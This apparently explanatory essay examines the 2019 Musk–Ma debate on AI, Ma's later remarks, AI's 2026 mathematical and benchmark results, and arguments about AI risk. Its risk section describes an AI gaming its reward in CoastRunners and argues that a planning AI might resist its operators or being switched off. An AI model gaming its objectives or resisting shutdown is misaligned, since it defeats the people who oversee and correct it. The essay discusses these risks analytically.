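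Ma may have meant that people are better at loving, not at working out whom someone will love. In *Jack Ma brings some big picture wisdom to Davos*, the media entrepreneur Arianna Huffington recalled him telling a business forum in New York that love is something "machines never have". He may well be right, since nobody has shown that a machine feels anything.

Machines can produce the outward signs of empathy, though. In a 2023 study, John Ayers and colleagues asked health professionals to compare doctors' and ChatGPT's answers to 195 medical questions from a public forum, without telling them who had written each answer. The professionals rated 45% of the chatbot's answers as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with under 5% of the doctors'. The doctors were volunteers who wrote much shorter replies, and a kind answer doesn't show that its writer feels anything. Still, a patient reading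 an answer may not be able to tell whether a person or a machine wrote it. In principle, Ma could be right that machines cannot love even if they surpass people at every task, as Musk argued they would.

Ma therefore advised people to develop what he called LQ, the "Q of love", alongside IQ and EQ, the popular measure of skill with emotions. Huffington first heard him use the idea at a JP Morgan conference in 2017, where he said that a person could become "a money machine" and asked what use that was. At Davos he said that people need a high EQ to succeed, a high IQ if they do not want to lose quickly, and a high LQ if they want to be respected. By the time he met Musk he had gone further, saying that people would need LQ to survive. He gave no way to measure LQ, and it works better as moral advice to care about other people and leave the calculating to machines than as a third test score.

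### What Ma hoped AI would do

Musk said he hoped the machines would be nice, while Ma hoped they would help people understand themselves. Ma said people had spent 200 years trying to understand the outside world, and he was excited that AI would turn their attention inwards. He raised this benefit several times, more often than any other.

His clearest reason was health. He said most diseases come from our own behaviour, so people who know themselves better will live longer and healthier lives, though not necessarily happier ones. He did not say how AI would bring this about. A program that compared millions of medical records with patients' diets and sleep might well find causes that no single doctor could see. Alibaba already used its understanding of people to sell them things. Knowledge of a person's habits can help that person or a company, and Ma did not discuss who would hold it.

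He returned to the theme in July 2020, in a video message to the next WAIC. According to Alizila's *Jack Ma Calls for Wisdom and Innovation at World AI Conference*, he said the Covid-19 pandemic had shown how little people knew about themselves and the Earth, and that machine intelligence had to be combined with human wisdom. This time he gave an example, a program built by Alibaba's research institute that looked for signs of the disease in CT scans and took 20 seconds per case.

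Ma wanted the benefits of technology to go to people alive now. In his last speech, after the exchange about Mars, he returned to the 7.4 billion people on Earth (nearer 7.7 billion by 2019) and said that technology should help them live better and healthier lives. He also asked people to take responsibility for today and leave some solutions for tomorrow, because the young would find them. He used the word "mistakes" for what others called disasters, and he trusted people to correct them. People learned to live with cars and electricity this way, after both had killed many users before there were seat belts and fuses, but the approach depends on someone still being able to correct the mistake.

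### College smart and street smart

Ma said that the "college smart", by which he meant people with academic learning, worry about AI. He said that the street smart, who have practical experience, think AI is great fun and want to change themselves to embrace it. His phrase "people like us" included Musk among those who were not afraid, although Musk had said minutes earlier that, for a computer, talking to a person would be like talking to a tree.

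This argument is weak because it is about who holds an opinion, not whether the opinion is true. It also describes the people inaccurately. Bill Gates, who left Harvard to start Microsoft, said in 2015 that he was concerned about superintelligence. The same year, Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist, compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Musk has a physics degree. Ma fits his own description better than any of them. He failed China's college entrance examination twice, taught English, and then built Alibaba without any technical training.

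Ma's remark makes more sense given his definition of clever. In his terms, college smartness is cleverness, and he was sure machines would be cleverer than people. People whose standing depends on what they know would then have the most to lose, and might mistake their own loss for everybody's. That could explain why some academics are afraid, though they might also be the first to notice a real change.

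Ma said that 99.99% of predictions are wrong. He could have added that anyone who has run a business for 20 years has heard many forecasts of ruin and seen most of them fail. But experience is a guide to things that have happened before, and nobody, whether they had learned on the street or in a college, had any experience of a machine smarter than people.

### Decades of pain

*Jack Ma comments on AI era in a dialogue with Elon Musk* (Xinhua, 2019) said that Ma had "painted a rosy picture" of AI. He had been much more pessimistic in April 2017, when he told a conference of Chinese entrepreneurs that over the next 30 years "the world's pain will be much greater than its happiness". *Alibaba's Jack Ma Expects the World to Experience Decades of 'Pain'* (Cendrowski, 2017) reports that he also forecast social conflicts that would hit every industry, and wanted AI policy to soften the loss of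 jobs.

In June he went further, telling CNBC that the first technology revolution had caused the First World War, the second had caused the Second, and the current, third one "may cause the Third World War" (Segarra, *Jack Ma*, 2017). According to The Independent, he was travelling the world to tell heads of government to move fast, because "you have to repair the roof while it is still functioning". But he was calm about robots taking over, saying in the CNBC interview that "humans will win", as summarised in Axios' *Jack Ma* (2017).

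Ma's historical argument is weak. Railways and factories shaped how the First World War was fought, but historians usually explain its outbreak by alliances, nationalism and the decisions of a few governments. Ma did suggest how technology could lead to war, however. At Davos he said that each technology revolution "makes the world unbalanced", and that people who do not act together will fight each other. In his account, some people grow rich, others lose their living, and the resulting anger leads to conflict, even if machines have no desires of their own.

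Ma feared what people would do to each other once machines had upset the economy, but he rejected the idea that machines would control people. These views are consistent, since someone who thinks AI is only a tool has good reason to worry about the people using it and to raise that worry with governments and schools, as Ma did.

Ma did not always keep the two apart. WRAL TechWire's *Jack Ma* (2017) reports that in September 2017 he told people not to be scared of AI but to prepare for major disruption to jobs. *Jack Ma says stop looking to manufacturing growth for jobs* (De Vynck, 2017) reports that at the same event he called such worries "very normal" and said people had felt the same about the steam engine. In the Hangzhou speech about AlphaGo, he dismissed fears that technology would replace people, destroy jobs and widen the gap between rich and poor as "empty worries", although he had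 forecast the pain himself in April.

Then at Davos he said that AI and big data were "a threat to human beings", whereas in Shanghai he said that AI was not a threat. In Davos he probably had livelihoods in mind, because he went on to say that technology should enable people and that robots would kill a lot of jobs. He also said in Seoul that the next 30 years would be tough. He mentioned almost none of this in Shanghai, apart from warning that everyone would be in trouble if schools did not change.

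Ma was less sure than he sounded that machines would never control people. He asked Musk how people could "make sure that the machines are always the toys and tools" of humans, which implies that they might not be. A moment later he said that control by machines was impossible and that he never thought about it.

### Ma's statements since 2020

In October 2020 Ma criticised China's financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. The following month the authorities halted the share sale of Ant Group (formerly Ant Financial) and ordered it to overhaul its business. Chen (2024) reports in *Jack Ma pushes AI drive in rare speech since Ant crackdown* that the sale would have been the largest in history. Ma largely disappeared from public view for the next few years. Since then he has talked about AI mostly to his own staff and to teachers at schools and charities that he or Alibaba supports, and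 nobody has pressed him as Musk did.

Ma reappeared in Hangzhou in March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, to talk about education at the Yungu School, which Alibaba funds. He said machines surpass people in both physical and mental strength but have only a "chip-core", while humans have a "heart", according to TechNode's *Alibaba founder Jack Ma returns to China and gives school talk* (2023). He had drawn the same distinction about Go, and now applied it to ChatGPT, which could write a passable school essay.

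At Ant's 20th anniversary in December 2024, Ma said AI would bring changes beyond everyone's imagination over the next 20 years. The Korea Times (2024) has him adding that this "doesn't mean AI can dictate everything", while Chen (2024), in *Alibaba Founder Jack Ma Says AI Will Change Everything*, translates the verb as "decide". "Decide" fits better, because "dictate" sounds like a remark about machines ruling people, and Ma's next sentence was that success or failure would depend on whether people could create something valuable and unique. He was most likely telling the staff of a payments company that technology alone would not save it.

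He came closer to the subject of his dispute with Musk in April 2025, two months after a meeting between President Xi Jinping and leading entrepreneurs had brought him back into favour. He told Alibaba employees that AI should serve people, not replace them, according to *Alibaba's Jack Ma wants AI to serve, not lord over, humans* (Ding, 2025). "We're not trying to make machines more like humans", he said, repeating almost exactly what he had told CNBC in 2017. The aim was for machines to understand people, "to think like us and do things we can't". Such a machine would be much more than the toy he had described to Musk. He also said that technology was not just about conquering the stars and the oceans, which may have reminded some listeners of Musk's plans for Mars.

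In January 2026, Ma told rural teachers that the question was no longer whether to use AI but how to teach children to use it well, according to TechNode's *Alibaba founder Jack Ma says children should be taught how to use* (2026). Geopolitechs' *Alibaba Founder Jack Ma on AI and Children's Education* translates him as calling curiosity "the true source of computing power".

On 3 March Ma took the leaders of Alibaba and Ant to the Yungu School and sounded more urgent. He said AI had arrived faster than many expected and would eliminate some types of jobs (Peng, *Jack Ma makes rare appearance with Alibaba leadership to discuss AI*). No one was truly prepared, he said, and "this change will come very quickly" (Chen, 2026, *Jack Ma and Top Alibaba, Ant Executives Discuss Schooling Changes*). He repeated that AI has chips and people have hearts (Zhu, *Jack Ma Visits Hangzhou Yungu School to Discuss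 AI*). In June he planted rice outside Hangzhou with Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, and other managers. *Hard work and endurance* (Shen, 2026) interpreted the outing as a signal of resilience while the company deepened its commitment to AI.

Ma still thinks, as he did in 2017, that machines will beat people at calculation and memory, and that people have something else, which he places in the heart. But his message has become more urgent. In Shanghai in 2019 he told people not to worry, and in 2026 he told them to hurry, which is closer to what he told governments in 2017 than to anything he said to Musk. He also now talks less about what machines can never do and more about what their makers ought to do. In 2025 he said technologists were responsible for ensuring that AI knows and supports people. Wu, meanwhile, said in September 2026 that machine thinking could one day be 1,000 times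 greater than human thinking, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold*.

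## Can people build something smarter than themselves?

Ma made his argument in pieces, several minutes apart. During the exchange about education, he said that man can never make another man and "cannot even make a mosquito", so people should have confidence in themselves. Later, when he called control by machines impossible, he said that people invent machines and that "according to the science" people can never create another animal smarter than themselves. After Musk answered, Ma added that he had never seen a computer invent a human being. CGTN summarized his view the same day, saying he believed computers can never surpass human intelligence because humans made them.

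Ma's argument that machines must be less intelligent than the people who make them depends on a further premise, that makers can put into a thing only what they already have. He never stated it, but it is an old and natural idea. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned computer had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Ma's evidence is that people cannot match even a mosquito, so they can hardly expect to surpass themselves.

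Ma had already undermined the premise on stage by saying that computers remember and calculate better than people. By his own account, people had made something that surpassed them in certain mental abilities. He could keep his conclusion only by maintaining that memory and calculation are not what makes anyone smart, which he did by distinguishing between clever and smart.

### The science Ma appealed to

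The law Ma mentioned does not exist in any science, and he gave no source for it. The mathematician John von Neumann considered a similar idea in a 1948 lecture. He observed that a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, which suggests that things are always less complicated than their makers. He then described how a machine could build a copy of itself by following a stored description and passing a copy of the description on. If the description changes slightly, the new machine can be more complicated than the original. Von Neumann concluded that complexity has to fall only when the maker is below a certain level of complexity, and living things are clearly above that level.

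A theorem from information theory sounds more like Ma's law. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, such as a long string of digits, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. If a program *p* produces an object *x*, then K(*x*) ≤ length(*p*) + *c*, where *c* is a fixed constant. So no program can produce anything much more complex than itself. But complexity in this sense is not intelligence, since a page of coin tosses is more complex than a page of Euclid. The program that trained AlphaGo Zero was short compared with the network it produced. By this measure the network was hardly more complex than the program, yet it played Go far better than the people who wrote the program.

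Philosophers have also tried to derive a limit on machines from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic has a true statement that it cannot prove. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), John Lucas argued that a person can see that the statement is true, and so no machine can equal a mind. But the person has to know that the system is consistent, and nobody knows this about a system as complicated as a mind. Even if Lucas were right, a machine could fail to prove such statements and still be better than any person at the rest of mathematics.

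Human intelligence is not a physical upper limit either. An adult brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts, and the birth canal limits the size of a baby's head. A data centre can be much larger and use much more power.

Ma was right about the mosquito, and nobody has built one since. In 2016 Craig Venter's institute made a bacterium with a synthetic genome of only 473 genes, but the researchers had to put the genome into an existing cell. In 2024 a large team published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, which is still far from building a fly.

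But building an organism is different from building an intellect. A mosquito has to grow from an egg, feed, fly, heal and reproduce, and a program that proves theorems needs to do none of this. Nobody can build a sparrow either, but an airliner flies about twenty times as fast as one. Ma's mosquito example would be relevant if thinking required a living body. He may have believed that it does, since he said immediately afterward that wisdom comes from the heart, but he offered no argument for it.

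### Musk's reply from evolution

Musk said that people "can definitely make things smarter than ourselves". He said that humans had not always existed, and that the earliest civilisations were primitive, with people trying to avoid being eaten or to survive the winter. Now people have heating and grow food. He said that things had become "way smarter" and would continue to do so, and that humans were not the last step in evolution.

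In Boreham and Ding's transcript, Musk moves quickly from evolution to the growth of civilisation, though the two work differently. People 10,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today. They had no central heating because nobody had yet worked out how to make it. Later generations did so by building on what earlier ones had learned.

Evolution refutes Ma's unstated premise that a mind can only be produced by something at least as smart. Natural selection has no intelligence, yet it produced people from much less intelligent ancestors. But this does not show that people can do the same on purpose, or how long it would take them. Evolution took around four billion years. It also has no particular tendency towards intelligence, as the success of bacteria shows, so it gives no reason to expect a smarter "next step".

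Neither man mentioned the most familiar counterexample, that parents often have children smarter than themselves. Ma, a former teacher, must also have had pupils who surpassed him. He could have answered that parents do not design their children's minds, but modern AI developers do not really design their models' minds either. They set up a training process and often cannot explain in detail what it produces.

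In *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?* (1952), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby argued that a machine could surpass its designer by trying variations at random and keeping those that won. The designer would only need to recognise a win, not know the good moves. By 1959 Arthur Samuel of IBM had a checkers program that learned to play better than he did.

Ashby's answer depends on the fact that checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives the example of breaking a large number into its prime factors, which is hard to do, though anyone can check a proposed answer by multiplying. People can therefore train a machine to find things they could never find themselves, as long as they can tell when it has succeeded. If Ashby was right, machines should surpass people earliest where success is easy to check, and latest where checking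 is slow, expensive or open to dispute. The evidence since 2019 fits this pattern fairly well.

### Do machines only recombine human work?

A better version of Ma's claim rests on how large language models are trained rather than on a law of nature. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so perhaps they can only rearrange what people have already thought. On this view, a model may contain more knowledge than any one person has, as a library does, but it can't go beyond what people have put into it.

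A recent result in geometry is a good test. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture held that every space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly, without creases. An internal OpenAI model disproved it in December 2026 by constructing an exception. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that the proof for one exception passed a check in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. The accompanying papers also conclude that there are infinitely many exceptions.

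OpenAI gave two proofs, and one of them relies heavily on human ideas. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, writes that it follows a programme Morrison had helped to develop as a research mathematician. It uses "lasagna modules", which Morrison, Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich had defined in a paper published in 2022. (The computer check covers the other proof, and Morrison has invited people to help write one for this.)

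A sceptic can fairly say that people made the tools, but the tools had been in print for four years and no person had used them to settle the question. Morrison and his co-authors' work in turn uses Khovanov homology as its input, which Mikhail Khovanov had introduced about twenty years earlier. If building on other people's ideas rules out originality, then nearly all human mathematicians are unoriginal too. AlphaGo Zero is an even harder case for the sceptic, since it had no human games to recombine.

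The sceptic could still demand new ideas as well as new proofs. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) points out that a common way of dividing mathematical work into tasks such as proving, checking and explaining starts only once somebody has a claim to prove. Coming up with the claim is separate work, and a machine could be superb at proving conjectures without ever having proposed one worth proving.

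### Two challenges

When Musk disagreed, Ma asked him for an example of an animal or thing made by people that was smarter than people. Musk answered with chess and Go, then asked Ma for something that humans do better than a computer, "and then let's see if that happens". Ma did not name anything at that point.

Musk had the harder challenge. A Go program is better than people at Go but cannot do anything else, so he had not really produced a thing smarter than people. Pocket calculators had been better than people at arithmetic since the 1970s, and nobody called them smart. Ma only had to name something people still did better than machines. In August 2019 he could have named holding a sensible conversation, writing a working program from a description, proving an important theorem or folding a shirt. Musk had set no deadline for machines to catch up.

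### Mathematics, examinations and software

In 2019, proving an important theorem would have looked like one of the safest examples of something machines couldn't do, and it remained so for about seven years. De Toffoli and Duede list some of AI's mathematical results from 2026 in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. In May, AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow and is one of seven problems with a $1 million prize. In October, it released solutions to hundreds of other open questions.

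On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, puts the tightest possible limit on how far the count of prime numbers can differ from a simple estimate. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in that language. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that a week earlier forecasters had expected a solution around 2035, and in July they had expected it in the 2040s.

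The Riemann proof was joint work. In the letter that Mowshowitz reproduces, Alpöge describes steering the project towards combining two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting. Claude then took over much of the technical work and made suggestions that astonished Alpöge, who wrote that it "far outpaced me near the finish line". People did less in other cases. Anthropic credits an internal Claude model with settling the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every well-behaved linear transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space must leave some smaller part of that space in place. The answer is no. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. For *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself independently rebuilt the formal proof and passed it through three checkers.

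Anthropic and OpenAI also settled a 1979 conjecture by Leslie Valiant within hours of each other. Both proofs show that no method for computing the permanent, a number obtained from a square table of figures, stays fast as the table grows. Quanta Magazine reported that P versus NP, the better-known problem of whether every answer that is easy to check is also easy to find, was still open in early December.

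De Toffoli and Duede are unimpressed by the Riemann proof. They argue that a proof should be something people can share, understand and gain insight from, and that the AI proofs have done none of this. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has done much to promote Lean, said "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*). This is close to Ma's distinction between cleverness and wisdom, since the machine was clever enough to get the answer but people have yet to gain wisdom from it.

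The complaint is a reasonable account of what mathematicians want, but it is a weak defence of Ma because it concerns what people have understood, not what machines can do. A machine proving something people cannot follow is closer to Musk's picture of the chimpanzee watching the humans. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

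People still seem to be better at explaining mathematics. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, calls AI's record at explaining proofs "decidedly mixed" and warns that too much polish can leave a text "easy to read and hard to learn from". Tao expects AI to improve considerably, but notes that a good explanation is less clearly defined than a correct proof. This fits Ashby's reasoning, because only a reader can say whether an explanation helped, whereas a computer can check 17 million lines of Lean.

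Machines have improved just as fast at examinations, which are easy to mark. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) presented about 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts in over 100 subjects, keeping only questions that leading models got wrong. The best model in the paper scored 8%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2%. These scores slightly exaggerate the improvement, because the newer model could use tools and the selection of questions guaranteed low scores at the start. Some of the official answers are also wrong. The research organisation FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers.

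No person could come close to 74.2% on the exam, since hardly anyone can answer specialist questions in both ancient languages and quantum chemistry. But someone who knew the answer wrote each question. The model outscores every individual expert on the exam as a whole, though it may not outperform every expert in their own field.

The research group METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. GPT-2, the model of 2019, managed tasks that take a person about two seconds. By early 2025 the figure was about 50 minutes, and in February 2026 METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at roughly 14 hours, with a margin of error from 6 to 98 hours. The strongest models of late 2026 often complete jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They are also very good at short, hard problems. At the 2025 world final of the main university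 programming contest, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems under the same five-hour limit as the human teams, the best of which solved 11.

### Creativity and empathy

Ma wanted schools to teach painting, singing and dancing because he thought creativity would remain human. But most people cannot tell poems written by machines from poems written by people. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) showed 1,634 people a mix of poems by famous poets and imitations by ChatGPT. The participants identified the source correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and another group rated the imitations more highly. Few participants read poetry regularly, and they may have preferred the imitations because these were easier to follow. The study shows that a machine can write poems that ordinary readers like, but not that it can write a great poem.

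Research ideas allow a stricter test, because someone can try them out. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024) had 49 researchers and a language model write ideas for projects on language models, using the same topics. Reviewers who did not know the source rated the model's ideas 5.6 out of 10 for novelty on average, against 4.8 for the researchers' ideas. In a follow-up the next year, 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out an idea assigned at random. When reviewers scored the finished projects, the model's lead disappeared, so its ideas had sounded better than they were. Those models are now old, and mathematical results from 2026 show that newer ones can produce ideas that work, at least where a computer can check them.

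Empathy looks different depending on what researchers measure. Katja Schlegel and colleagues (2025) gave six language models five standard tests of emotional intelligence, in which the test-taker reads about a situation and picks the best response or the likely feeling. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people. Dariya Ovsyannikova and colleagues (2025) asked 556 people to rate written replies to someone's personal experiences. The raters found the AI's replies more compassionate than those of trained crisis-line workers, even when they knew which replies came from the AI.

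But people care who is replying. In nine experiments by Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025), more than 6,000 people read replies written by AI and found them more empathetic when they believed a person had written them. Someone in distress may want another person to give up some time and actually be sorry, which better wording will not provide. Ma's answer about love holds up well here, although it is more about what people want from each other than how smart they are.

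### Learning from experience

Ma defined being smart as learning from experience, and people still seem to need far less experience than AI does. A child of 13 has heard fewer than 100 million words. Meta trained its Llama 3 model, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion word fragments, more than 100,000 times as much. A teenager can learn to drive in about 50 hours, while companies train self-driving cars on millions of miles of driving and many more in simulation.

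Machines also have an advantage, since a company can copy whatever one of them learns to all the others overnight, whereas a nurse who retires after thirty years on a ward takes most of that experience with her.

François Chollet, a French software engineer, designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to measure the ability to learn a new rule from a few examples. The second version appeared in March 2025. At least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts, while the leading models scored under 5%. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%. The third version, released the following month, consists of small video games without instructions. People could finish the games, but the leading models initially scored below 1%. Because scores on the second version rose so much within a year, the low initial scores on the third are weak evidence of a lasting gap between people and models.

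### Where people still lead

In 2019, folding a shirt would have been one of Ma's best examples of something people do better than machines. In November 2025, however, the American company Physical Intelligence showed a robot folding unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without stopping. Robots have also improved at running. The winning robot at Beijing's humanoid half-marathon took 2 hours 40 minutes in 2025 and a little over 50 minutes in 2026, several minutes faster than the human world record.

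General housework is much harder. In a competition Stanford researchers ran in late 2025, simulated robots had to complete 50 long household tasks. The winning team scored 26%, including credit for partly finished work. A plumber who crawls under an unfamiliar sink has to see, reach, feel and improvise at once. Practicing this kind of work is slow, and mistakes break things.

People are also more dependable over long stretches without supervision. METR's headline figures are for a 50% chance of success, which is too low for most jobs. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people almost five hours, but for an 80% chance, the task length fell to about 27 minutes. A small error early in a long job can spoil everything after it, and a person is more likely to notice the error. In Alpöge's timeline, the Riemann proof took about six weeks from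 the first breakthrough, and he chose the direction of the work for much of that time.

### What would settle the argument

Ma's claim that people cannot make anything that surpasses them intellectually has proved false in mathematics. An AI model settled the invariant subspace problem, which generations of mathematicians had failed to do. Its makers could not have supplied the answer because they did not know it. The same kind of model also writes software and answers questions in medicine and law, unlike the Go programs Musk cited. This makes it a much better counterexample to Ma's claim than any Musk could have given in 2019. Musk's own forecast, that machines would surpass people "in every single way", has not yet come true.

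Whether these models are smarter than people overall depends partly on what "smarter" means. People who judge by breadth of knowledge and difficult problems solved would say yes, while those who judge by learning quickly, working reliably alone and handling the physical world would say not yet. Ma meant a wisdom that comes from having a heart, so for him no test score could settle the question.

The rest of Ma's argument can be tested. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. If it did, that would refute the idea that machines only recombine human work, except in a sense that applies equally to Einstein. A fair test of learning from experience would give a machine and a capable person the same unfamiliar job, the same instructions and a few months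 to learn it, and have judges compare the work without knowing who did it. The job should include some physical work and some decisions whose results take weeks to appear. If machines won such tests across many trades, Ma would be left with his argument about the heart. If they kept losing despite far more computing power, he would have been right about experience, though still wrong about the science.

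## Would smarter machines be dangerous, and should people act before they exist?

Neither man said much in the Shanghai debate about whether AI is dangerous, although people remember it as an argument about that. Musk argued at length that machines would be vastly smarter than people, but a machine could surpass people at every task without harming them, and he gave no reason to think machines would hurt anyone. He asked what to do in such a situation, said he was not sure, and added, "But I hope they're nice." The worst behaviour he predicted from a machine was impatience with slow human speech. He twice assumed there was no danger, first when he moved on to the "benign scenario" and again when he turned to birth rates and supposed that "AI is fine".

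Ma offered no more detail than Musk. He ruled out machines controlling people but did not name a law, a test or an off switch that would keep people in charge. Better schooling was the closest he came to proposing a safeguard.

### The step Musk left out

The argument Musk needed starts with the fact that developers cannwrite down everything they want an AI to do, so they train it by rewarding something they can measure and hope the two roughly match. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game, by rewarding points. The program found a lagoon where it could steer the boat in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the course, but the program scored about 20% more than human players.

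In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so becoming more intelligent would not make a machine kind. He also argued that many of the same means are useful for very different goals. A system that designs drugs and a system that trades shares will both do better with more money, computing power and information, and neither will achieve its goal if somebody switches it off. A machine that can plan in the real world might therefore resist its operators even if it didn't hate them or fear death, and the better it was at planning, the harder it would be to stop.

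In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) warns that AI systems smarter than any person may have "drives and desires" that differ from those of their overseers, and abilities that people cannot effectively constrain. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic is also very worried about future models, although in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) he calls most current language models "pretty well aligned", meaning that they mostly behave as people would want.

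The usual reply is that capability alone doesn't give a machine motives or power. A chess program plays better than any living person but doesn't mind losing or being switched off. People want to survive because evolution favoured ancestors who did, and the program has no such history. Intelligence doesn't guarantee power among people either. The cleverest people in a country rarely run it, and a brilliant adviser without money, staff or access can only give advice.

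This reply works well for a chess program but less well for AI agents, which developers train to pursue a goal through many steps and around obstacles. Such an agent can behave as though it had a motive without having feelings. Companies also give agents passwords, budgets and access to other computers, because agents are not much use without them. The two sides' main disagreement, which Musk and Ma did not discuss, is over whether the persistence agents learn in training will spread beyond the assigned task, and whether companies will give agents access faster than they learn to supervise its use.

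### Ma's 99.99%

Ma didn't worry about any of this because he thought nobody could foresee it. Early in the conversation, he said that 99.99% of people's past predictions about the future were wrong. Musk asked, "Including that one?" Ma agreed and said that the few correct ones were right by accident. Musk replied that 80% of statistics are false and, when the audience stayed silent, explained that he was joking.

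Musk's question was a good one, because Ma made many predictions himself. In Boreham and Ding's transcript, he expects people to live to 120 and young people to find the solutions that are missing today. Near the end, he is "100% sure" that people will live longer. An objection to all forecasts about AI would also apply to the forecast that it will be harmless.

Musk came back to the subject when they discussed education. He said people are always wrong to some degree and should learn whatever helps them predict the future with less error. They should make a prediction, see how far off it was, and adjust. He called this being "less wrong", which is also the name of the website where Hubinger's essay appeared and where many people who fear AI publish.

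A common way to score weather forecasters is to give each forecast a penalty of (*p* − *x*)², where *p* is the stated probability of rain and *x* is 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. On a wet day, a forecast of 70% gets a penalty of 0.09 and a forecast of 50% gets 0.25. One day proves little, but averages over a few hundred days show who knows more about the weather. Forecasters can improve because they find out each day whether it rained. No such record exists for civilisations building superintelligence, so on this question Ma's doubts deserve more respect than his figure.

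He presumably chose 99.99% for effect. Taken literally, though, it leads somewhere he would not have liked. Suppose somebody predicts that AI will kill everyone, and that this prediction has the same 0.01% chance of coming true as any other. The expected loss is the probability multiplied by the number of lives:

0.0001 × 8,000,000,000 = 800,000

That is about two-thirds of the world's annual road deaths, which governments work hard to prevent. By this reckoning, someone who thinks only one prediction in 10,000 comes true should still want people working on the problem.

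But the same calculation would justify fear of anything. Anyone can make up a catastrophe, such as a radio telescope that attracts hostile aliens, and give it a 0.01% chance. A thousand such inventions would have an expected loss of 800 million lives, and some would require opposite precautions. Building AI might kill everyone, but so might failing to build the AI that would have stopped a pandemic. Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it sensible to believe in God, has the same difficulty. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, puts a report on calls to slow AI down under the heading "Pascal's-AI-wager". Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, takes the dangers seriously, but in *The Adolescence of Technology* he also criticises people who thought about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way" and called for extreme measures without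 the evidence to justify them.

A 0.01% chance is not too small to act on if the estimate is based on evidence. The Dutch long built the sea defences of their most populous provinces to withstand a storm expected once in 10,000 years, which is a chance of 0.01% a year. Their engineers calculated that chance from records of past storm tides, whereas Ma's figure was a guess.

Many people who fear AI do not rely on tiny probabilities. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. At that probability, the expected loss is over 800 million lives, and the point about invented catastrophes is much weaker, because there cannot be a thousand separate dangers that each have a 10% chance of killing everyone. The estimate is weak because it is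 one person's judgement and isn't based on a historical record like the one for storm tides.

How much people should do also depends on what they would have to give up. Cutting a test computer off from the internet takes little effort and makes sense even if the danger is very unlikely. Stopping AI research for ten years would be a very large sacrifice, and would need much better evidence than Ma's figure or the researcher's.

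### Mistakes and second chances

Ma also stayed calm because he trusted people to correct their mistakes, which he called the best assets of human lives. He left problems he could not solve to other people, and if nobody could solve them, he would "just let it be". The Next Web's *Elon Musk seemed unhinged ‘debating’ AI with Jack Ma* (2019) described that remark and Musk's speech about tall spires just before it as the exchange that best captured the difference between the two men.

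Engineering has often improved in the way Ma describes. After two Comet airliners broke up in the air in 1954, investigators put another Comet in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure inside until the cabin split. They traced the failure to metal fatigue, and manufacturers changed their designs. The people on board had died, but aviation recovered because there were still engineers to learn from the crashes and passengers to benefit. Errors are useful when the damage is limited and people notice it in time to change course.

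Leaving problems to others is often sensible. Ma did not have to cure malaria himself, because other people had the training and the time. This approach fails if everyone takes it, or if there is too little warning to find a solution in time.

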